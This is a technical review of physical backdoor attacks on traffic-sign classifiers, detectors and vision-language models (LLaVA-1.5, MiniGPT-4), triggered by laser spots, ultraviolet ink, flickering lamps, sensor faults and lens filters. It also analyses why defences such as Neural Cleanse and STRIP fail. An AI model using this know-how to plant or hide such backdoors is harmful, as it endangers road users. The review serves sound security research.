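None of these studies uses the same light and signs to compare a backdoored network with a clean one that an attacker has been able to study. The share of LaserMark's lit signs that a clean network misreads is also unknown, and the infrared studies suggest that it could be high or low. Zimmer and colleagues checked that their classifier still read the sign correctly when the lamp lit it without a pattern. But in Kühr and colleagues' experiments, a plain circle of infrared light fooled most networks at a distance. Their display was brighter than its surroundings and hid part of the sign, so the effect may depend heavily on how strong a spot is and what it covers.

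A fairer comparison would also let the attacker choose the best place for the spot when attacking the clean network, as methods without a backdoor do, and would place the spot at random when testing the backdoor.

The two kinds of attack may differ most in how bright the light must be. The best red and green training spots were faint, so a backdoored network might respond to light too weak to disturb an ordinary one. If so, the backdoor attack would work in stronger daylight, or with a spot that people are less likely to notice. Testing this would require dimming a laser in steps and recording the lux on the sign each time, as Zimmer's team did for infrared light. Xu and colleagues give no lux readings for their photographs, so the brightness of their spots can't be compared with those measurements.

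## Backdoors switched on by ultraviolet light and other optical means

A laser spot is one of several optical triggers that an attacker can switch on as a car approaches. In two studies, researchers planted backdoors in sign recognition networks and triggered them with fluorescent ink, which is almost invisible until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow. Other researchers have used flickering lamps, faults in the camera's wiring and coloured filters on the lens. All of these need more access beforehand than a laser does, whether to the sign, the car or the victim's surroundings, but some produce a trigger that varies less from one picture to the next.

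### Ink with two states

Fluorescent ink absorbs ultraviolet light, which people cannot see, and emits visible light. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *ITPATCH*. A molecule in the ink absorbs a photon and enters an excited state. Over the next few nanoseconds it loses some of the energy to its surroundings, then emits the rest as a new photon. Because the new photon has less energy, its wavelength is longer. A red photon at 620 nanometres, for instance, has about 59% of the energy of an ultraviolet photon at 365 nanometres.

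Changing the lamp's wavelength changes how brightly the ink glows but not its colour. The constant colour suits a backdoor because networks trained on one colour of laser spot rarely responded to another. The ink also fixes the trigger's shape and position, so an attacker only has to light the inked area with the ultraviolet lamp instead of keeping a laser spot on the sign.

Fresh ink is transparent when the lamp is off. Yuan and colleagues left some on a sign for up to five days and found that it slowly became visible, reaching an opacity of up to 10%. They judged this too faint for passing drivers to notice or cameras to detect. However, an attacker waiting for a particular car might have to leave the ink on the sign for much longer than five days.

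*ITPATCH* attacks an ordinary network with no backdoor by searching for the colour, size and position of inked circles that will fool it. It reports success rates above 98% in dim light for making a network misread a sign or see one that is not there. A backdoor lets the attacker use one kind of mark on every sign and choose the wrong label in advance. But since glowing ink can evidently cause errors on its own, some of the errors attributed to the ink backdoors may come from the ink alone. Neither of the two backdoor studies reports how often a clean network misreads the same lit signs.

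### A glowing heart that hides, invents or misnames a sign

*FIGhost*, from May 2025, uses a red heart on the upper half of the sign. The team chose the heart by scoring real graffiti on six criteria, including how common the motif is and how much harder it makes the sign to read. They reasoned that people who saw it glowing would take it for ordinary graffiti.

For the training images, the team photographed glowing ink in different ambient light, at different distances and with the lamp at different strengths. They could not photograph every combination, so they treated pairs of photographs as the first and last frames of a video and generated the frames in between. For each altered image, software chose one of the resulting hearts at random, resized it and blended it into the sign. *FIGhost* attributes the attack's robustness to this variety but does not test a network trained on just one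 version of the heart. *LaserGuider*'s training images varied much less, because it used a single relative size and opacity for all the drawn spots of one colour.

The heart fits inside a square with this side length:

side = (height × width) / (4 × height + 2 × width)

The formula uses the height and width of the box around the sign. It gives the largest square that fits at that position on a triangular sign, the shape with the least room. If the box is square, the heart's square is one-sixth as wide and covers 2.8% of the box's area. A circular laser spot at the scale that worked best for red and green covers about 9%.

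The attack can aim to hide a sign, make a model detect a sign that isn't there, or make it misidentify a sign. For the first goal, the team labelled the altered images as containing no sign. For the second, they covered a sign with white, added the heart and labelled the result "stop". For the third, they added the heart to an ordinary sign and changed its label to "stop". *LaserGuider* tested only the third, because its classifiers always received images cropped to a sign.

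The team planted these backdoors in two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11, and in two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which give text answers to questions about images. They asked the vision-language models what the sign was and what the vehicle should do. They made the poisoned answers by having another language model replace the sign's name and the recommended action in unpoisoned ones.

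They then took 104 photographs of real signs marked with glowing ink. The camera and the lamp were both 5 metres from the signs, and the ambient light was 1,000 lux. The table gives the success rates for models trained on GTSRB, a German dataset of traffic sign images.

| Goal | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11 | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide a sign | 99.0% | 98.1% | 100% | 97.1% |
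| Invent a sign | 97.1% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Misname a sign | 100% | 96.2% | 100% | 96.2% |

The attack worked about as well on models trained on TSRD, a Chinese traffic sign dataset. Its lowest success rate on either dataset was 94.23%, or six failures in 104 photographs. The detectors' scores on ordinary signs fell by an average of only 0.14 points.

These rates are higher than those for laser spots, but the test was easier. The camera, lamp and ambient light stayed the same in the main test, while the LaserMark photographs were taken on city streets from 5 to 30 metres away. GTSRB and TSRD also consist of close-up pictures of single signs, so a detector trained on them learns little about finding signs in a street scene. The results still show that a light-activated backdoor can work in a detector as well as a classifier.

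The vision-language models' answers sometimes revealed the attack. In one example, the backdoored model described a speed-limit sign as a stop sign "with a heart drawn on it". When asked what the vehicle should do, its output was to stop, but it also mentioned the number 100 on the sign. The model had therefore detected the speed limit but still produced the attacker's answer. A developer who saved the model's answers would have a plain-language description of the trigger, which a detector's label and box do not provide.

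The missing test of clean models also matters because LLaVA-1.5 produced an instruction to turn left when shown a blank white sign with no heart. A model that generates instructions for blank signs may do so even without a backdoor, although it would be unlikely to output "stop" as consistently as the backdoored models did.

### Daylight, distance and a puzzling result for sunny weather

The team repeated the misnaming test under other conditions, changing one at a time.

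| Condition | Faster R-CNN | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 lux | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |
| 2,000 lux | 92.3% | 95.2% | 91.4% |
| 3,000 lux | 88.5% | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Cloudy | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Sunny | 95.2% | 96.2% | 94.2% |
| Rainy | 90.4% | 93.3% | 90.4% |
| Foggy | 88.5% | 87.5% | 92.3% |

The results for light and weather are hard to reconcile. All three models did better in "sunny" weather than at 2,000 lux, yet a sign in direct sun can receive 100,000 lux. If both results are right, the sunny tests must have taken place in deep shade or when the sun was very low. *FIGhost* gives no light readings for the sunny tests, so they are not evidence that the attack works on a sunlit sign, and the decline between 1,000 and 3,000 lux suggests that it would not.

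The attack also succeeded much less often when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign, because the sign was then too small in the picture. The team argues that this hardly matters, since vehicles act on a sign only once they are close enough to recognise it. But a car at 50 km/h covers the last 20 metres in about a second and a half, and its software may already have read the sign correctly several times by then.

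Moving the lamp to within 5 metres of the sign made almost no difference, but beyond 20 metres the attack could fail. A weaker lamp also reduced success, to between 84 and 89% at the lowest power tested, but raising the power above a certain point brought no clear gain. The team attributes this to saturation, meaning the ink's molecules cannot absorb light any faster. This is doubtful, because each molecule stays excited for only a few nanoseconds, and a lamp several metres away could not keep more than a tiny fraction of them excited at once. More probably, the heart was already bright enough and the success rate had little room to rise.

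### Random shapes in green ink

Wu and colleagues developed a second ink backdoor, FRBAT, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Instead of a fixed symbol, they use irregular four-sided patches of green. To make one, their software picks four random points in a square and calculates the area they enclose:

area = ½ × |the sum of (xᵢ × yᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₊₁ × yᵢ) over the four corners|

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the coordinates of corner i, and the corner after the fourth is the first. The software keeps the shape if its area is between 4.9% and 5.1% of the square's area. Otherwise it picks four new points. It fills the accepted shape with greens taken from photographs of real glowing ink and blends it into a sign image.

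The formula given earlier for mixing a drawn trigger into an image applies here, with α set to 0.2 inside the shape and zero outside it. For example, green ink with RGB values of (60, 255, 80) would change a white pixel from (255, 255, 255) to (216, 255, 220), a pale green. Because the shape and position vary, colour is the most reliable clue for the network to learn, so an attacker would not need to copy an exact outline onto the sign.

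Wu and colleagues first tested the attack with drawn triggers on the German dataset GTSRB, BelgiumTS and the Chinese dataset CTSRD. They altered 5% of the training images and trained four classifiers on each dataset. The table shows the averages over the four classifiers.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy without a backdoor | Clean accuracy with a backdoor | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
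| GTSRB | 96.4% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| BelgiumTS | 94.9% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| CTSRD | 74.3% | 75.8% | 97.6% |

On two datasets, the backdoored networks classify ordinary signs slightly more accurately than the clean networks do. This is probably random variation between training runs, since there is no obvious reason why false labels would help. The attack success rate for ResNet-18 on GTSRB also gives an idea of how large that variation is. It is 97.5% in the main results and 94.5% in a later table for what appear to be the same settings.

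### Physical trials by day and by night

For the physical trials, the team put a sign on a tripod and lit the ink from 1 to 4 metres away, with the sign turned by up to 25 degrees to either side. At 1 and 2 metres, the attack succeeded 90 to 100% of the time by day and by night. In daylight, the pattern was no longer clearly visible at 3 metres, so the team recorded no success rates at 3 or 4 metres. At night, the rate was still 90 to 100% at 3 metres, and it ranged from 50 to 100% at 4 metres, depending on the angle. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten trials at each position.

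The attack therefore worked from farther away at night but was little more successful up close. The team's lamp has a broad beam, so moving it from 2 to 3 metres away spreads its light over roughly twice the area. Daylight also contains ultraviolet light, so ink on a sunlit sign should glow slightly all the time. The much stronger visible light hides this glow and can easily hide the extra glow from a lamp too.

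It is unclear why *FIGhost* worked at 5 metres in 1,000 lux while this attack failed at 3 metres by day, even though the two teams used lamps of the same power and similar wavelength. Ordinary daylight is far brighter than 1,000 lux, which may be enough to explain the failure, but Wu and colleagues give no light readings. Differences in the ink or in how widely the lamps spread their light could also matter.

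The team also filmed the sign for a minute while switching the lamp on and off. The network classified the sign correctly before they applied the ink and when the fresh ink was not glowing. When the ink glowed, the network output the target label, with 99% confidence the first time and at least 79% after that. Aged ink might activate the trigger even with the lamp off if it has a greenish tint, since Yuan and colleagues measured an opacity of up to 10% after five days and FRBAT's networks learn to respond to a patch at 20% opacity.

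### Whether the number of altered images explains the poisoning results

Wu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for ResNet-18. At 1%, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on GTSRB but only 9% of the time on BelgiumTS. They conclude that the attack is more effective on larger datasets. A natural explanation is that success depends on the number of poisoned images used in training, and 1% of a larger dataset contains many more of them.

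Their results allow a rough check. GTSRB has 39,209 training images. Wu and colleagues do not state the sizes of the other two training sets, so the counts below use the sizes of the standard versions, about 4,600 images for BelgiumTS and 4,200 for CTSRD.

| Poisoning rate | GTSRB | BelgiumTS | CTSRD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 392 images: 91.1% | 46 images: 8.8% | 42 images: 72.8% |
| 2% | 784 images: 92.7% | 92 images: 19.2% | 84 images: 92.5% |
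| 5% | 1,960 images: 94.5% | 230 images: 95.3% | 210 images: 97.5% |
| 10% | 3,921 images: 97.2% | 460 images: 98.5% | 420 images: 99.6% |

The number of altered images explains the difference between GTSRB and BelgiumTS. The attack works on both with about 400 altered images, though that is 1% of GTSRB and nearly 10% of BelgiumTS. On BelgiumTS, the success rate jumps somewhere between 92 and 230 altered images, and the smallest number tested on GTSRB is already above that range.

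This explanation does not fit CTSRD, where about 42 altered images gave a success rate of 73%, while a similar number gave 9% on BelgiumTS. The two datasets are about the same size, so neither the number of altered images nor their share of the dataset explains the gap. ResNet-18 classified only about two-thirds of CTSRD's ordinary signs correctly, and a network that has learned the signs poorly may be easier to mislead with a patch of colour. CTSRD was also the most vulnerable dataset when the team shrank the patch to 1% of the image, with a success rate of 95%, against 53% on GTSRB and 6% on BelgiumTS.

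In the table, the BelgiumTS results for a poisoning rate of 2% and for a patch covering 2% of the image are identical to two decimal places. These were different experiments, so one pair of numbers was probably copied by accident. An error here would not affect the comparison at 1%.

If the number of poisoned images matters more than their share of the training set, Xu and colleagues' 806 images might still plant a laser backdoor after a developer mixed them into a set of a million. But they would make up only about 0.08% of that set, while the lowest share Wu and colleagues tested was 1%, and their experiments used only drawn triggers.

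### Stripes from a flickering lamp

Light can also carry a trigger that people do not notice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, used LED lamps that flicker too fast to see. As in GhostStripe, the camera's rolling shutter turns the flicker into stripes across the picture. The team could colour the stripes by flickering the red, green and blue light at different times.

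The attacker installs the lamp where the victim will register their face, so the system stores striped pictures under the victim's real name. Nobody has to tamper with a dataset or change a label. Later, the attacker stands under a similar lamp and hopes that the stripes will cause the system to identify them as the victim.

In simulations where the network trained on the striped pictures, attacks with coloured stripes succeeded 86 to 89% of the time, with up to three attempts per attacker. In tests with real lamps, two phones and five volunteers, they succeeded 10 to 40% of the time, again with three attempts allowed. If the attempts were independent, 40% would mean a success rate of about 16% per attempt. The lamp was half a metre from the phone in these tests. In a further test on one of the phones, the attack succeeded 20% of the time at 1 metre and failed at 1.5 metres.

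The physical tests used face verification, in which a finished network compares a new picture with a stored one. No network was trained on the striped pictures, so the tests also did not involve a backdoor in the usual sense. They show that matching stripes can make two people look alike to a network, but not that a network can learn to respond to real stripes. Traffic sign recognition has no step for registering a stored picture, so an attacker would have to poison the training data instead. Li and colleagues suggest that flickering light could threaten cars at night but did not test this.

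### A mark made inside the camera connection

*Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack* (Oyama, Okura and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor triggered by a device rather than by light. The attacker connects the device to the link between the camera's sensor and the car's processor. On command, it corrupts part of the data, which puts a small coloured patch in the top left corner of the picture without changing anything on the road.

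The team trained a classifier on GTSRB with 2,000 altered images, about 5% of the total, and "speed limit 120" as the target label. They then pointed a camera at sign pictures and injected real faults. The attack succeeded on 91% of 420 images, and the network read 83% of undisturbed images correctly. (The paper's abstract gives these two figures the wrong way round.)

For comparison, Oyama and colleagues photographed printed sign pictures that already had the same patch on them, and the attack succeeded only 11% of the time. They blame small shifts in where the patch appeared, which the direct connection avoids. However, they had trained the network with the patch always in the same corner, and random placement made a large difference for laser spots. Training with the patch in varying positions might have raised the success rate on the prints considerably, so the 11% may understate how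 reliable photographed triggers can be.

### A filter on the car's own lens

A coloured filter changes the whole picture instead of adding a mark to it. *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) models the filter as a fixed amount added to each colour channel, up to 15% of the channel's range. A search finds the three amounts that a trial network learns most easily. In tests with three real filters, two networks and two datasets, the attack succeeded 90.5 to 96.2% of the time.

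A network trained with just one colour shift also gave the target label for 76 to 82% of images with other, random colour shifts. The team fixed this by adding training images that had random shifts and their true labels, after which random shifts almost never triggered the backdoor. Clean accuracy also rose slightly.

A laser backdoor seems to respond to a narrower range of colours, although Xu and colleagues did not test it under ordinary coloured lights. Jiang and colleagues' result shows that a network may learn a much broader trigger than the attacker intended. The attacker might be able to prevent this by adding correctly labelled images of signs under ordinary coloured light to the training data.

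### How these triggers compare with a laser spot

The table compares the triggers by the access they require, what people can see, the distances tested and what might lead someone to the attacker.

| Trigger | Access needed beforehand | What people can see | Distance in tests | Possible traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laser spot | None | The spot, while lit | Camera 5 to 30 m from the sign | Visible light during the attack |
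| Ultraviolet ink | Must touch each sign | The glow, while lit | Camera effective to about 20 m in one study; up to 2 m by day and 4 m at night in the other | Ink that stays on the sign |
| LED stripes | Lamp where the victim registers | An ordinary-looking lamp | Failed at 1.5 m | The lamp |
| Sensor fault | Device wired into the car | Nothing on the road | Does not depend on distance | The device |
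| Lens filter | Filter fixed to the car's camera | The filter | Does not depend on distance | The filter |

The sensor fault and the lens filter avoid the problems of daylight and aiming because they act on the camera itself. But the attacker needs access to the particular car, and may then have simpler ways to interfere with it. The attacker also cannot switch off the filter from a distance, so it affects every sign of the chosen type until someone removes it.

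Ultraviolet ink is the closest alternative to a laser. *FIGhost* marks lasers as traceable and ultraviolet ink as untraceable, because people can see a laser's light and follow it to its source. This is reasonable with regard to the beam, since an ultraviolet lamp is harder to notice, particularly in fog.

A glowing red heart on the sign is at least as easy to see as a laser spot, though, and Wu and colleagues mention that parts of the sign without ink may also reflect a faint purple. Calling the attack "untraceable" is too strong, because the ink stays on the sign after the light is off, and anyone with an ultraviolet lamp can find it. A laser leaves nothing behind, so an investigator who wanted to know why a car had misread a sign would have better evidence from ink.

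The attacker also has to reach each sign first to apply the ink, a problem that led Xu and colleagues to use lasers. The signs in the *FIGhost* tests stood only 1.5 metres high. Ink gives the attacker a trigger with a fixed position and shape, but an attacker who cannot reach the sign unseen has to use the laser instead.

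## Defences in the data, in the model and at the camera

A developer can look for a backdoor in the training images, in the finished network, or in each camera image while the car is driving. Xu and colleagues tried five defences across these three stages, and none of them stopped the laser backdoor. Defences tested against fluorescent-ink backdoors had mixed results. Other researchers have built detectors for projected light, but tested them only on adversarial examples.

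A defence's miss rate on altered images means little without its false alarm rate on clean ones, and vice versa. For example, a filter that flags every image misses no altered images but raises a false alarm on every clean one.

### Filtering the training images

Activation Clustering tests whether the images under one label are of two kinds. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, passes every training image through it, and records the activations of a late layer, a list of numbers that summarises what the network has extracted from the image. An algorithm then splits the images under each label into two groups with similar activations. In the target class, the genuine "stop and yield" signs should form one group, because the network recognises the sign itself, and the altered images should form the other, because the network responds to the spot.

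When Xu and colleagues applied this method to their poisoned training set, it missed 90% of the altered images and flagged 29% of the clean ones. For 806 altered and 16,130 clean images, that means:

altered images caught = 0.10 × 806 ≈ 81

false alarms = 0.29 × 16,130 ≈ 4,678

Fewer than 2% of the flagged images would be altered, compared with 4.8% of the whole set. A developer would do better to delete images at random, because deleting the flagged images would leave about 725 altered images among 11,452 clean ones, raising the altered share to 6%.

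Xu and colleagues think the method failed because laser-marked and clean images produce similar activations. That would explain a filter that performed at chance, flagging about 29% of each kind of image, but this one did worse than chance.

The rule for deciding which group to flag may be responsible. A common rule is to flag the smaller group, because altered images are normally a minority within their class. But if the "stop and yield" class was of average size, it had about 244 genuine images and 806 altered ones, so the rule would have flagged the genuine signs even if the algorithm had separated the two perfectly. The same rule would also produce many false alarms in the other 65 classes. Xu and colleagues give neither the rule they used nor the size of the target class, so this is only a possibility. A developer could look at a few images from each group instead of using the rule.

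Spectral Signatures also compares activations within a class, but gives each image a score:

outlier score = ((activations of the image − class average) · v)²

Here v is the direction in which the activations in that class vary most. The developer removes the images with the highest scores. The method relies on altered images being a minority that lies far from the class average. It found only 8% of the altered images, or about 64 of 806.

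This result could also arise because altered images outnumber genuine ones in the target class. Suppose the 244 genuine and 806 altered images form two tight clusters. The class average then lies 23% of the way from the altered cluster to the genuine one. The genuine images are 3.3 times as far from the average as the altered images, so their scores are about eleven times as high, and the method removes them first.

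Both results are surprising because the laser attack uses false labels and a patch-like trigger, and Abbasi and colleagues describe filters of this kind as effective against many such attacks. Repeating the tests with far fewer altered images, or with a larger target class, would show whether the laser spot or the number of altered images made the filters fail.

*FIGhost* tested a simpler treatment of the data, compressing all the training images as JPEGs. This discards fine detail and can destroy triggers made of tiny pixel changes, but the paper's trigger, a glowing heart, is much too large to be removed this way. After compression, the attack still had a success rate of at least 96.15% on all four models, and it succeeded on one more of the 104 photographs for YOLOv11. A laser spot would presumably survive compression as well. The test also does not match the paper's own threat model,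 in which a developer never handles the training images.

Xu and colleagues did not try two defences that seem better suited to their attack. One is the search mentioned earlier for near-identical pictures with different labels, which does not depend on activations. The other is to draw spots on correctly labelled signs before training. If a developer added 4,000 correctly labelled images with red spots, only about 17% of the red-spotted signs in the training set would have the attacker's label, so training would do little to link red spots to that label. The network might still learn to tell the attacker's spots from the developer's if they looked different. Jiang and colleagues used the same principle to narrow the range of colours that triggered their lens-filter backdoor.

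### Searching a finished network for a small trigger

A developer who receives a finished network may have no training data to inspect. Neural Cleanse works in this situation by trying to reconstruct a trigger for each label. It searches for a pattern, and a mask that determines where and how strongly the pattern covers the image, by minimising this cost for each label t:

cost = average loss(network((1 − mask) × image + mask × pattern), t) + λ × (sum of the mask's values)

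The first term is small when the network gives label t to the covered images, whatever sign they show. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Each value in the mask lies between 0, which leaves the pixel unchanged, and 1, which replaces it.

The method relies on the backdoor being a shortcut. Turning every sign into "stop and yield" should normally require covering much of the image, but in a network with a sticker backdoor a mask the size of the sticker is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the mask sizes for all labels and looks for one that is unusually small:

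anomaly index = |mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × median deviation from the median)

Suppose the median mask covers 60 pixels and the median deviation is 10. A label whose mask covers only 20 pixels has an index of 2.7, above the usual threshold of 2, so the developer would suspect a backdoor. With a 45-pixel mask, the index would be 1.0, which is below the threshold.

A large trigger removes this contrast. If the spot covers a tenth of the sign, the mask that reproduces it may be no smaller than the masks for other labels. In the test by Xu and colleagues, 95% of the other labels needed smaller masks than the target label, which they attribute to laser spots being larger than stickers.

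Size is probably only part of the reason. The best red spot covered about 9% of a square crop at 35% opacity, so if the software blended it with the sign, a mask that reproduced it would add up to only about 3% of the image. A backdoor also adds a new way to reach the target label without obviously removing the old ones, so it should not make that label's mask one of the largest. Perhaps "stop and yield" needs a large mask in any network, or the search failed to find the smallest one. Running Neural Cleanse on the clean network would help settle this, but Xu and colleagues do not report doing so.

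The ink attack by Wu and colleagues also evaded Neural Cleanse, with anomaly indices below 2 on all three datasets. Their green patches covered 5% of the image at 20% opacity, equivalent to an opaque mask over only 1% of the image. This makes it harder to explain the evasion by trigger size alone.

### A detector that does not look for the smallest trigger

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for any trigger that makes a network give one label to nearly all images. If it finds one, it treats the network as having a backdoor without comparing labels, even if the other labels have triggers of the same size.

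The defender needs a few clean images and the network's output probabilities, but not its weights. They choose a type of trigger, such as a patch, and start with a random example. A simulated annealing search then changes one thing at a time, such as a pixel, the position or the shape. It keeps every change that improves the trigger and, early on, some that make it worse, so that it does not get stuck on a mediocre solution.

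The ordinary attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search, because a small improvement often changes no labels at all. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a continuous version:

score = average of 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × d))

For each image, d is the probability of the target label minus the highest probability of any other label, and λ controls how sharply the score changes near zero. With λ = 10, an image with d = −0.4 contributes 0.02, and one with d = −0.2 contributes 0.12. The ordinary rate would count both as failures, so a search using it could not rank the second trigger above the first.

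On a public collection of networks, the method perfectly separated clean classifiers of German traffic signs from backdoored ones, whether the trigger was an opaque patch or a pattern blended across the whole image. Neural Cleanse did worse on the collection as a whole. The new method also detected triggers that slightly warp the image.

None of the eight kinds of attack that Popovic and colleagues tested used projected light. A laser spot would be easy to describe for the search as a disc or rectangle with a colour, size, position and opacity. But the defender has to set a maximum trigger size, and setting it too high causes false alarms. On small pictures of handwritten digits, where triggers could cover 13% of the image, the search found patches that redrew the digit even in clean networks, and detection was no longer perfect. A laser spot at the best size for red and green covers 9%.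 A plain disc cannot redraw a sign as freely as an arbitrary patch, so a search limited to discs might allow larger triggers without as many false alarms.

Setting the detection threshold is also a problem. Popovic and colleagues use a threshold of 95% for the warping attack. For another attack, which adds faint noise, the best triggers they found scored an average of 93.4% on backdoored sign classifiers and 75% on a dataset of animals and vehicles. Clean networks scored far lower, so a suitable threshold existed, but a developer with only one suspect network would not know where to set it.

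### Repairing a network without knowing the trigger

A developer can also try to remove a possible backdoor by changing the network's weights. Xu and colleagues tested no repair methods, so the evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' ink attack.

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means training the network further on clean images. Wu and colleagues did this for 100 passes through 5% of the clean images, and the attack success rate stayed above 85% on all three datasets. The network already labels clean images well, so their loss is low and further training changes the weights only a little. The images also contain no green patch, so the training does not penalise the network for responding to one.

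Fine-pruning first removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, because some of them may serve only the backdoor. The attack still worked on GTSRB, but its success fell sharply on BelgiumTS and CTSRD once the team removed more than 100 neurons, and they consider the defence effective on those two datasets.

They also tried four more elaborate methods:

- MCR (mode connectivity repair) searches for a path between two sets of weights along which the network still classifies clean images well, then uses weights from somewhere along the path.
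- NAD (neural attention distillation) fine-tunes a copy of the network, then trains the original to respond to the same parts of clean images as the copy does.
- I-BAU searches for a change that makes the network misread many clean images, trains the network to give the right labels despite it, and repeats the process. If the search finds something like the trigger, the training weakens the backdoor.
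- FT-SAM is fine-tuning with a stricter goal. Instead of lowering the loss only for the current weights, it lowers the highest loss that any small change to the weights could cause. This tends to disturb the neurons that a backdoor depends on more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

The goal of FT-SAM can be written as:

minimise over w: the maximum of loss(w + e), for all changes e no larger than r

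The table gives the attack success rate after each repair, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Repair | GTSRB | BelgiumTS | CTSRD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.52% (93.23%) | 95.29% (96.96%) | 97.47% (65.79%) |
| MCR | 94.44% (92.07%) | 96.67% (96.60%) | 98.88% (63.49%) |
| NAD | 89.35% (94.67%) | 91.21% (97.11%) | 98.63% (63.69%) |
| I-BAU | 12.07% (94.45%) | 82.00% (94.19%) | 85.70% (43.73%) |
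| FT-SAM | 0.52% (95.51%) | 93.86% (95.06%) | 76.71% (59.67%) |

FT-SAM almost eliminated the backdoor on GTSRB but left it nearly intact on BelgiumTS. I-BAU's effect varied similarly between datasets. On CTSRD, it reduced clean accuracy by 22 points, and the attack still succeeded more than 85% of the time.

Wu and colleagues describe these two methods as sensitive to the dataset but do not explain why. The number of clean images available for the repair may be part of the reason. If the team used 5% of each dataset, as they did for fine-tuning, they had about 1,960 images for GTSRB (roughly 46 per sign class) but only about 230 for BelgiumTS and 210 for CTSRD (fewer than four per class). Repeating the GTSRB repair with 200 images would test this explanation. The number of images would not explain the results for fine-pruning, which worked on the two smaller datasets and failed on the largest.

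A developer could not tell which repair had worked, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, which the developer does not have, and clean accuracy is little help. After FT-SAM, the BelgiumTS network still read 95% of ordinary signs correctly, almost the same as the GTSRB network, although only one of them had a working backdoor. Applying fine-pruning and FT-SAM one after the other might work in more cases, but Wu and colleagues report only separate tests.

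### Checking each image for a trigger

The remaining defences examine images while the car is in use. STRIP (short for "strong intentional perturbation") blends the incoming image with a series of random clean images and records the network's output for each blend. An ordinary stop sign blended with many other signs should produce many different labels, whereas a strong trigger should still produce the target label nearly every time.

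STRIP measures this variety with entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

The sum runs over the probabilities p that the network gives to each label. If four labels share the probability equally, the entropy is 2 bits. If one label has 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends and flags the image if the average is below a threshold.

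Xu and colleagues set STRIP's threshold to flag 5% of clean images, and at that setting it missed 63% of the laser-lit signs. They think real laser spots vary too much to produce the same label consistently when the sign is blended with other pictures. Faintness could also make the labels inconsistent, since blending a lit sign half and half with another picture halves the contrast of the spot.

STRIP's 37% detection rate for lit signs is much better than that of either training-data filter, but its false alarms would make it hard to use on the road. If one sign image in 10,000 had a laser spot on it, STRIP would flag about 500 clean images and have a 37% chance of flagging the lit one. That is more than 1,300 false alarms for every real detection. A car that ignored every flagged image would discard one clean sign image in twenty.

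STRIP was even less effective against the glowing heart in *FIGhost*. It reduced the attack success rate by an average of 2.88 percentage points across four models, equivalent to three photographs out of 104. *FIGhost* suggests that the image STRIP overlays can cover the heart, because the heart is on the main part of the sign and varies in transparency. The paper gives no false-alarm rate with these results. A threshold set to produce fewer false alarms would also catch fewer hearts, so the two studies do not show that ink is harder to detect than a laser.

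Xu and colleagues also designed a defence for someone who already knows the colour and shape of the laser spot. The software looks for matching areas in the image, removes them and fills the gaps from the surrounding pixels. This roughly halved the attack success rate, but more than 48% of attacks still succeeded. The software missed many spots because steep angles and uneven lighting had changed their appearance.

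The defence also reduced clean accuracy by 14%, because the software mistook parts of ordinary signs for laser spots. Such mistakes are likely because many signs have red borders or blue backgrounds. The loss of accuracy would affect every journey, even if the car never encountered an attack. In practice the defence would probably perform worse, since a manufacturer would not know which colour to look for, and removing red, green and blue spots would damage more signs than removing one colour.

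### Detectors built for adversarial light

Several defences are designed to detect projected light, whether or not the network has a backdoor. Their tests used adversarial examples, so the results apply to laser backdoors only if the laser light looks similar to the light in those tests.

*Laser Guard* (Chi and Msahli, 2025) builds on the observation that laser spots and beams usually cover a considerable area, contrast strongly with their surroundings and vary little inside. The software first estimates which part of the image the laser has changed, then uses simple statistics to decide whether that part is abnormal. It filtered out about 70 to 75% of laser-altered images of signs and 80% of laser-altered images of other objects.

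Detection took about 24 milliseconds on average for spots and 57 for beams. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces one every 33 milliseconds, so software running at these speeds could check every frame for spots but not for beams.

This detector examines the light itself, so it should not matter whether the light fools the network through a backdoor or an adversarial attack. However, if a backdoor responds to fainter spots than an adversarial attack needs, those spots would lack the strong contrast that Chi and Msahli rely on. Testing their software on the LaserMark photographs would show how much this matters. The detector's value also depends on how many ordinary signs it would reject because of reflections or coloured shapes.

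The infrared study by Zimmer and colleagues includes a detector for their own attack. The small squares in their patterns add shapes and edges that an ordinary sign doesn't have. The detector uses Segment Anything, a general model that divides an image into separate shapes, and flags the image if the number of shapes exceeds a threshold.

With the camera still, a threshold of 22 shapes reduced the attack success rate to about 2% and gave an F1-score of 99%. The F1-score combines two quantities:

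F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged images that had a pattern, and recall is the share of patterned images that the detector flagged. In images from a moving car, the best threshold was nine shapes, the F1-score fell to 85%, and 25.3% of attacks still succeeded. The team attributes the decline to signs up to 30 metres away, which are small and hard to divide into shapes.

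The F1-scores make the detector look better than it is, because most of the test images had a pattern. In the moving-car set, 1,158 images had one and 476 did not, so a detector that flagged every image would have had an F1-score of 83%. Clean accuracy, which is more informative, stayed at 96.6% with the detector in use, so the detector rejected few ordinary signs. But the team chose the thresholds on the same images it used to report the results. The large difference between the two thresholds also suggests that a car would have to adjust the threshold as it approached a sign.

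This detector would probably miss a laser spot, even a bright one, because a single spot, like a glowing heart, adds only one or two shapes to a sign.

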